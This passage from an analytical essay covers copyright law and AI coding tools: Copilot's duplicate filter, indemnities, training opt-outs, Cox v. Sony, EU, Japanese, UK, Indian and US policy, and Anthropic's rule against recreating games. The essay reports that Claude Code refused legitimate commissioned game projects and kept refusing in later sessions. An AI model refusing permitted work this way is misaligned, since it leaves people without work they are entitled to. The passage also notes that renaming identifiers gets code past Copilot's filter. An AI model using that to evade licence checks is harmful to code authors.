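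The discussion of substantial similarity used a short Python function that turns a number of seconds into phrases such as "a tea break ago". Without its comment and spaces, the function has 183 characters, so the filter should catch an exact copy. Renaming the function and one variable cuts the longest unchanged stretch to about 110 characters, which is under the threshold, although a court would probably still find infringement. A JavaScript translation would also get through. The filter helps developers avoid copying code by accident, but it does little to stop anyone who sets out to remove a licence.

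It also misses code found only outside GitHub, code published since GitHub last refreshed the index (it does so every few months), and suggestions the developer has altered. A match shows only that the text is the same. Most of the repetition GitHub found in 2021 was stock text, and a developer who learns that a function appears in forty repositories under five licences still has to work out who wrote it.

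The blocking option does not work for Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks in the background. Even if an organisation has chosen to block matches, the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in the session log with a link to the original, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Someone then has to read the log to find the matches. The agent has this weaker safeguard even though it can write far more code in one session than a developer accepts line by line in a day.

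### Promises to cover customers' copyright claims

Most large vendors also offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them if a copyright owner sues over the tool's output and to pay what the court awards. Anthropic introduced its version near the end of 2023, after Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. These promises generally exclude free plans. GitHub includes its indemnity with Copilot Business and Enterprise, according to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*.

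In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic promises to protect paying customers against claims over their output and over the data it used to train the model. The general cap on Anthropic's liability, a year's fees, does not apply to this promise. Anthropic controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers. It owes nothing to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's changes to the output, from combining the output with other software, or from material the customer supplied. The promise also excludes patented inventions in the output and any use that the customer knew, or should have known, would infringe.

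A customer whose assistant reproduces someone else's function without being asked has a good chance of being covered. A customer who puts a GPL library in the working folder and tells Claude to rewrite it is much less likely to be covered, because the claim would arise largely from material they supplied. Under the same terms, the customer must defend Anthropic against claims over that material, or over any use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. A company that orders such a rewrite may therefore have to pay for Anthropic's legal defence as well as its own.

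Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes it a condition that customers of GitHub's tools either block matches or comply with the licences that Copilot cites. Customers who generate code through the Azure OpenAI service have the same choice, but those who generate articles or other open-ended text must block matches. The difference is sensible because public code often has a licence that a customer can follow, and a newspaper article usually doesn't.

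Microsoft's promise to its customers gives companies a financial reason to obey open-source licences, which most vendors' terms don't do. But the programmers who wrote the code can't enforce the promise, because they aren't party to it. The promise also fits badly with the coding agent. A customer who has selected the blocking option appears to have met the promise's condition, but the agent may still output matching code.

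A vendor's indemnity makes it harder for a volunteer to get a settlement from a company they think has shipped their code. In the hypothetical cases about the cost of a lawsuit, a company facing the owner of a registered GPL library expected to lose $415,000, which gave it some reason to negotiate. If the vendor bears that cost, the company has less to fear, and the volunteer faces an opponent that can afford a trial and has many other customers to consider. But an indemnity cannot cancel a court order to stop shipping the product, so a GPL author can still threaten to seek one.

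### Opting out of training

Whether people can keep their code out of training depends mainly on who controls the account or server that holds it. Business customers have the strongest position, because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it to train on what they submit. Under a change it announced in March 2026, GitHub trains on individual Copilot users' interactions with the tool unless they turn off a setting, but excludes business customers' interactions by default.

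Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages of their websites to leave alone. OpenAI said in 2023 that its training crawler would respect such requests. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, but many newspapers use it, and some also block crawlers by technical means.

A programmer whose project is on GitHub cannot edit GitHub's robots.txt. Moving the project to a private server would let the programmer control the robots.txt there, but an open-source licence lets anyone upload a copy to GitHub. The programmer also cannot forbid training in the licence and still call the licence open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow a licence to rule out particular uses.

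BigCode, a research project led by the AI companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, let programmers opt out of The Stack, the collection of permissively licensed code it published for training AI models. They could search the collection for their GitHub username and ask BigCode to remove their repositories from later versions. Removal did not affect models already trained on the code, and copies in other people's repositories might remain.

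A company can also leave copyleft code out from the start. Codeium, a rival of Copilot, advertised that it did so. To show that Copilot did not, Codeium turned off Copilot's filters, gave it a few lines of a header comment and got back the licence text of ffmpeg, a video program. The demonstration was marketing, and GitHub's own study had already found Copilot reciting the GPL. If the advertisement was true, leaving the code out protected copyleft authors better than any opt-out, because they didn't have to know about it.

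### What *Cox v. Sony* means for platforms

American law gives companies less reason to adopt such safeguards than it did before March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who repeatedly pirated music, and in 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but still held Cox liable for contributing to the piracy. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, not merely because it knew that some did. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

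A copyright owner who wants to hold GitHub responsible for a project that a user uploaded now has to show that GitHub meant to help with the infringement. GitHub had joined Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Pinterest in a brief that argued for this standard, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers*.

The ruling could eventually weaken takedown notices. Hosting companies act on them to avoid liability, so a host that faces less liability has less reason to act quickly. GitHub has not suggested that it will stop acting on them. If hosts did become slower, volunteers would lose more than large companies, because a notice is the only remedy many volunteers can afford, while Anthropic or Take-Two can sue the person who uploaded the code.

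How far *Cox* protects AI vendors depends on who makes the copy when a model reproduces protected work. If the user does, the vendor is in much the same position as Cox. Midjourney is making this argument against the film studios. If the vendor makes the copy, it is a direct infringer, whatever it intended. Even when the user makes the copy, a vendor's advertising can show the intent needed to hold it liable. Malus, which advertised its clones as an escape from open-source licences, would have trouble denying its purpose if one of them turned out to infringe.

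### Anthropic's rule against recreating games

By October 2026, people were using Claude to release many unauthorised games. Bhutia's *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* describes ArkWeb, which let players swing through Batman's Gotham as Spider-Man, and versions of *World of Warcraft* and *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* that ran in a web browser.

Late that month, Anthropic added two sentences to the prompt that Claude Code gives the model Opus 5.5. An X user called Chasm found them. In them, Anthropic told Claude to keep building original games, games in a familiar genre, and games from the user's own designs and assets, but not to build "a recreation of a specific existing game", even if the user had renamed it or called it original.

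Anthropic had not announced the change when Addy Osmani, a member of its technical staff, confirmed it on X on 30 October, explaining that "using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy". *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) reproduces the post, in which he also said the company was still looking for the right balance. He asked people to write to him if Claude refused to work on something they owned.

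The developer behind Conflict Simulations LLC, which makes custom digital editions of board wargames at the request of people who own them, was among those who complained. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports that the developer noticed the instruction around 27 October and objected on GitHub three days later that a blanket rule against games "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work". Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy covered all customers without exception. Staff later received both of the developer's support tickets. The developer also filed an appeal, asking Anthropic to aim the rule at real infringement and give professionals a way to verify their work.

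Claude was wrong to refuse if the clients hold the rights to the game. If they have only bought the boxed game, they may use its rules, which copyright does not protect, but the artwork and the text of the rulebook still belong to someone else. One commenter on the developer's complaint similarly argued that work for anyone except the rights holders was no different from any other reverse-engineered port. Claude would have had to ask the developer who held the rights and take the answer on trust.

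Claude also applied the rule inconsistently. The developer reported that Claude kept working on the projects after the instruction arrived, and refused only when asked to check whether the rule affected them. The refusals then continued in new sessions on the same code, perhaps because the project's saved notes or history now mentioned them. An instruction in a prompt influences what a model does but, unlike a filter, does not block anything by itself.

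On 5 November, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reported that Anthropic had revised the ban. Osmani admitted that Claude Code had been pushing back on game projects that "it should have just built". When someone asked for a copy of an existing game, Claude would now offer to build an original one in the same genre.

In the same weeks, other developers complained that Claude refused to reverse engineer software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* treats the new limits as an unconfirmed cause, and the timing may be a coincidence. Some of the refusals came from separate safeguards against hacking. Constantin mentions one developer whose anti-cheat code triggered these safeguards and another who had asked for a security review of their own game. Osmani's explanation covered only the recreation of games, so the other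 refusals are poor evidence of Anthropic's views on copyright.

### Why games and not copyleft code

Anthropic does not appear to have given Claude Code a comparable instruction about copyleft, although Blanchard had publicly used the tool to replace an LGPL library almost eight months earlier. Anthropic does have a general rule that forbids consumers to use its services to infringe intellectual property. Copilot's terms, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, forbid generating suggestions that the user knows or should know would infringe, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have published similar broad bans. These rules protect a GPL program as much as a game, but only if the output infringes and the company acts on it. Among these terms, Microsoft's condition about cited licences comes closest to a rule made for open-source code.

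Legal risk explains part of the difference. When judging infringement, a court would filter out a library's functions but not a video game's art, music, characters and story. In 2012 a federal judge held that a clone of *Tetris* infringed by copying the look of the pieces and the board, although anybody may use the game's rules. Nobody has found protected code in Blanchard's version of chardet. But Anthropic's rule went further than copyright does, because a game with the same mechanics and entirely new art can be lawful. *Cox* had also reduced the company's risk of being held responsible for what its American users do.

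Public pressure fits the timing better. Anyone could see the wave of clones, and decomp.dev closed on 15 October, less than two weeks before the developer noticed the new instruction. The chardet dispute interested mostly programmers, and Pilgrim had asked the maintainers to restore the licence but had not asked Anthropic to restrict its tool.

Favouring large companies is a poor explanation for the rule. Brandon Thomas had used the same model that month to recreate seven of Adobe's programs, but the rule gave Adobe no protection. It did protect small game studios, some of which had complained of clones, on the same terms as Activision. Anthropic gives itself the most specific protection, as its commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or to duplicate Anthropic's services.

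A rule for copyleft would also be harder to write. Rewriting a library is ordinary, usually lawful work, and the free-software movement relied on it when the GNU project set out to replace Unix, a proprietary operating system. A ban on recreating existing programs would also block similar projects in future. A narrower rule could require Claude to warn users who supply copyleft source code and ask for a version under another licence. The licence is often in the same folder as the code, so Claude could check it.

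Any such rule would affect only people who use the company's own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and write its prompt themselves. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids infringement but does not stop the model from answering. The two sentences about games were in Claude Code's prompt for one model, so even a developer using Opus 5.5 through other software might never have encountered them. A paying customer with a registered business, such as Conflict Simulations, is easier to restrict than an anonymous hobbyist with a downloaded model.

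## What legislators and governments have done

GitHub and Anthropic cannot change statutes the way they can change their own safeguards. Several governments have revised copyright law to address AI, or have proposed to, mostly in response to publishers, musicians and film studios. The same rules generally apply to programmers, because copyright law treats programs as literary works.

| | Training | Output | Who is best placed to use the rule |
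|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Ordinary infringement rules | Owners who control a website |
| Japan | Allowed, with a narrow exception | Ordinary rules, with copying usually presumed if the model trained on the work | Owners who sell data for analysis |
| UK | Commercial training needs permission | Ordinary infringement rules | Owners who can prove that the training took place in Britain |
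| India (proposed) | Allowed in return for a royalty | Ordinary infringement rules | Owners who register to be paid |
| US | Depends on fair use | Substantial similarity | Owners who can afford a lawsuit |

### The European exception

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them, and it expressly covers computer programs. Article 3, a separate exception for universities and other research bodies, does not cover the rights in software, so even researchers who mine source code normally have to rely on Article 4.

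Owners can opt out of Article 4 by reserving their rights. Open Future (2026), a European group that works on open access to knowledge, explains that for online material, owners must do this in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means. Companies then need permission to train on the reserved works.

In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg interpreted "machine-readable" strictly in a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that published a huge index of web images for AI training. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the court required an opt-out that automated systems could act on with the technology available when the copying took place. A notice that only people could understand was not enough.

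Software can act on an opt-out reliably only if everyone uses the same terms, and so far they do not. When Wolters Kluwer's article appeared, an internet standards group had drafted definitions of two terms and agreed on neither, while publishers and technology companies had launched several rival schemes. The European Commission plans to publish a list of opt-out methods that AI companies should respect and to review it at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports that the Commission's consultation evaluated seven methods and found strong disagreement. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support the same new signal for websites, according to Alissa Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really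 Means* (2026).

### Whether a licence file counts as an opt-out

An ordinary open-source licence almost certainly does not count as a reservation of rights. Software can identify the licence in many source files from a standard tag such as `GPL-3.0-only`. But the directive requires an owner to reserve the right expressly, and the MIT licence and the GPL grant permission without mentioning mining.

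A project could add a reservation separate from its licence. This might not conflict with the rule that an open-source licence must allow every use, because the reservation would remove only the statutory exception and leave the licence in force. A company could still train on the code, but only under the licence's terms. For GPL code, this would change little during private training, which the licence probably allows without conditions, but it would matter if the company released a model or output that contained the code. No court appears to have considered this argument, but it is the most promising use of the directive's opt-out for copyleft developers that I can see.

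The reservation also has to be where a crawler will look for it, and maintainers do not control GitHub's robots.txt. But Microsoft, which owns GitHub and is one of the four companies backing the new signal, could let each repository carry its own signal. Copies uploaded elsewhere might still lack it.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a study for the Commission looked at a registry that would recognise a work even after someone had reformatted or renamed it. Such a registry would suit open-source code better than a signal on a website, but it would have to recognise a function after a few name changes, which are enough to get past Copilot's filter.

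### What companies must disclose

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, wherever the company is based. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork but not from these two duties.

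The summary will rarely tell programmers whether a company used their code. The Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and for the web domains from which the company scraped the most material, generally the top 10%. GitHub counts as a single domain, so listing it doesn't show which repositories the company copied. If a company lists a public dataset such as The Stack, programmers can search it for their usernames, but a company that makes its own copy of GitHub has no such dataset to name.

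The Commission also sponsored a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt and not to break through paywalls. They also promise to take reasonable technical steps against infringing output and to give copyright owners a contact for complaints. A volunteer can complain without a lawyer. The company must handle the complaint fairly, but it does not have to pay anyone or retrain its model.

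Authors can't sue under these provisions, because the Act leaves enforcement to the Commission. Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* found in May 2026 that the duties had little practical effect on AI developers. The Commission could not fine developers until that August, so this finding may be premature.

### Like Company v. Google

In July 2023 a Hungarian news site published an article about a singer who wanted to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton (Bonadio, 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*). The site's owner, Like Company, sued Google over answers in which the Gemini chatbot drew on its articles. Courthouse News reported that Like Company's lawyer said at the hearing that the dolphin example illustrated a broader problem, and asked whether publishers' rights have any practical force against AI.

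In April 2025, a Budapest court referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, the first it had received about generative AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the judges heard the case in March 2026 and were still deliberating after their adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave a non-binding opinion in November.

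Advocate General Szpunar largely sided with AI companies on training, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported his opinion as a defeat for Google. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the two questions on training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles in the case. He nevertheless said that the mining exception generally covers training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional.

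The other two questions concerned Gemini's answers. Gemini can retrieve articles from the web and use them while composing an answer. Szpunar thought this could infringe the special right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. Whether it does depends on how the chatbot obtained the article, particularly whether it bypassed a paywall, and on how the answer uses it. An answer may repeat the article's facts, but it may not reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

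He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent the copying. That would put much more pressure on AI providers than the American intent test from *Cox*.

Open-source programmers do not have the press publishers' right, though the Court might apply similar reasoning to ordinary copyright. A coding agent that fetches a library from the web and reproduces its code would then risk infringing it. But the access part of the test would rarely help programmers, because they publish their code without a paywall.

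The competition scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion rests on 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but no competition authority has found that they can. If that premise is doubtful for a news publisher, it is more doubtful for the maintainer of a software library, who has already given the code to everybody.

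### Japan and Britain

Japan has one of the broadest copyright exceptions for AI training. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let people copy works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the expression in them. It covers commercial training and gives owners no opt-out, but it does not apply where the copying would unreasonably harm the owner. The government's usual example of such harm is copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. A data company is much more likely to own such a database than a volunteer project is.

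Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs narrowed this exception somewhat in 2024 guidance. Under the guidance, training a model to reproduce the expression of particular works goes beyond analysis, so the exception would not protect a model built to print the Linux kernel. The agency also said that courts will usually presume copying if an output is similar to a work in the model's training data, even if the user had never seen that work. This helps open-source programmers who can show that their code was in the training data, though they still have to show that the output is similar.

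Britain's rule is stricter than the EU's on paper. Its copyright exception covers automated analysis only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, like the EU's. Only 3% of respondents to its online questionnaire supported the plan, and 88% wanted AI companies to need a licence in every case. In March 2026 the government published the report and economic assessment that Parliament had demanded, and said that it no longer had a preferred option.

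That leaves the existing law in place, which is close to what the creative industries wanted. But a company can avoid it by training abroad, as Getty found when it had to drop its training claim. Open-source authors have the same right as Getty but much less money to find out where a model was trained. Many have already given permission through their licences.

### Payment without permission

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's commerce ministry proposed that AI companies be allowed to train on any work they can lawfully access in return for a royalty, and that owners have no right to refuse. A government-appointed committee would set the rate as a share of the revenue from the resulting AI systems, and one central body would collect and distribute the money. India's technology industry association, Nasscom, dissented and asked for a copyright exception that would let owners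 opt out.

Creators would have to register their works to be paid, but they would not need to belong to a collecting society. Music and film have societies that already know who their members are. India does not appear to have one for software, and a software project with hundreds of contributors would have to decide who registers and how to divide the money.

A payment scheme for code might give each project very little. If a scheme raised $500 million a year and shared it equally among 100 million public repositories (both figures are invented), each would get $5, or ten cents per contributor for a project with 50 contributors. Paying by popularity would give more to well-known projects, but somebody would then have to measure how much each one contributed to a model. Wolters Kluwer considers such measurement currently impossible in practice, so it expects any payment for training in Europe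 to need a collective scheme or a levy. It thinks licences suit retrieval better, because a provider can record which document its chatbot used for each answer.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) asks the Commission for a levy that would support a general fund for open information, with no individual right to payment. This is probably better for unpaid contributors than individual payments, because a fund could pay for a security audit of curl without finding everyone who ever wrote a line of it. Its managers would have to avoid favouring large institutions, which, unlike small projects, have people who write grant applications.

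Creative Commons also wants an EU registry of opt-outs, a broader research exception and better disclosure under the AI Act. Either a royalty or a levy could let companies pay to avoid copyleft, as the Software Freedom Conservancy feared, if the payment replaced the conditions of the licence. A levy could avoid this if, under the law, paying it did not settle any legal questions about output.

Rights holders have mostly asked for permission, payment and detailed lists of what companies used. By contrast, Biga's *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the opt-out against stricter rules. One barrier it lists is a presumption that an AI company used a work unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption would be among the most useful measures for a volunteer, because the company would have to search the training data instead.

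The European Commission's consultation on AI and copyright closed on 3 November 2026, according to its *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. The Commission invited answers from rights holders, AI providers, collecting societies and non-governmental organisations, among others. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that legislation could follow in early 2027. The review covers licensing and whether rights holders can find out what companies used.

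### The United States

Congress has not passed a rule on AI training, so courts decide whether it is legal under fair use. Two parts of the government have given judges different advice about fair use.

The Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report in May 2025. It said that copying for non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the output does not reproduce the works, but that taking expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing material is unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available. It also counted safeguards against infringing output in a company's favour. The Office accepted that a flood of competing works could harm a market, a theory that Judge Chhabria adopted the following month. Under this approach, AI companies have a stronger fair use case for public code than for pirated novels, because code is functional and anyone may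 download it.

The US Copyright Office recommended letting voluntary licensing develop without government intervention. It opposed a compulsory licence and an opt-out system, since copyright normally requires people to ask permission first. If licensing failed in some industry, the Office said, Congress could consider extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society's agreement also covers owners who are not members unless they withdraw. That would not work for open-source code until somebody founded a society that could represent its authors.

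The Justice Department sided with OpenAI on fair use in the New York litigation in 2026. In March the White House had said that it believed training does not violate copyright law, but that the courts should settle the question. It also suggested that Congress might let owners bargain collectively without breaking competition law. Neither the department's brief nor the Copyright Office's report binds a judge. If the department's view prevails, a GPL author and a newspaper will lose the same claim over training, but the newspaper will still have a paywall and perhaps a licensing contract.

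Members of Congress had several bills before them in autumn 2026. Kim (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, describes a flurry of copyright activity before the election recess. Three of the pending bills bear directly on training:

- The TRAIN Act would let an owner who believes in good faith that a company trained on their work obtain a subpoena for the records. If the company refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work.
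- The CLEAR Act would require companies to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they used before releasing a model.
- The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue companies that trained on their work without express prior consent.

The TRAIN Act would do the most for open-source authors, because they could ask about one repository without first filing a lawsuit. Large music and performers' organisations support it, but the right to ask would not depend on a rights holder's size. The consent bill might protect authors less than it appears to, since a company could argue that an open-source licence is already express consent. The company's opponents would answer that someone who chose the GPL in 2005 did not consent to training a model, and judges would have to decide.

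None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed lapses in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after winning them in November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bills had supporters in both parties, so they could still pass after the change of control, but President Trump would still have to sign them.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets and state whether these include copyrighted material. Datasets of code nearly always do, so a programmer can't tell from that statement whether a particular repository was used.

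### Directed rewrites

None of these measures covers someone who gives an agent one program and asks for a replacement. The AI Act's copyright duties fall on the company that provides the model, not on the user who supplies the program. The American bills are about training data. A programmer in Blanchard's position would have nothing to disclose under any of these measures, even though Claude read some of the old files during the work.

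Some of the exceptions may even help the person doing the rewrite. An agent that reads source code to work out what it does is arguably mining it under the EU's definition, and Japanese officials treat reverse engineering a program to study it as a use that does not involve enjoying its expression. These exceptions cover only the reading, so the new program can still infringe if it keeps protected expression. Szpunar drew the same line for news articles.

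Legislators could help without banning rewrites by requiring anyone who claims that an agent worked independently to keep the session record and show it to the owner of the original. They could also let courts presume copying if the record is missing. These rules would apply equally to rewrites of Photoshop and chardet, but they would help volunteers more, because volunteers usually cannot afford to get the record through a lawsuit.
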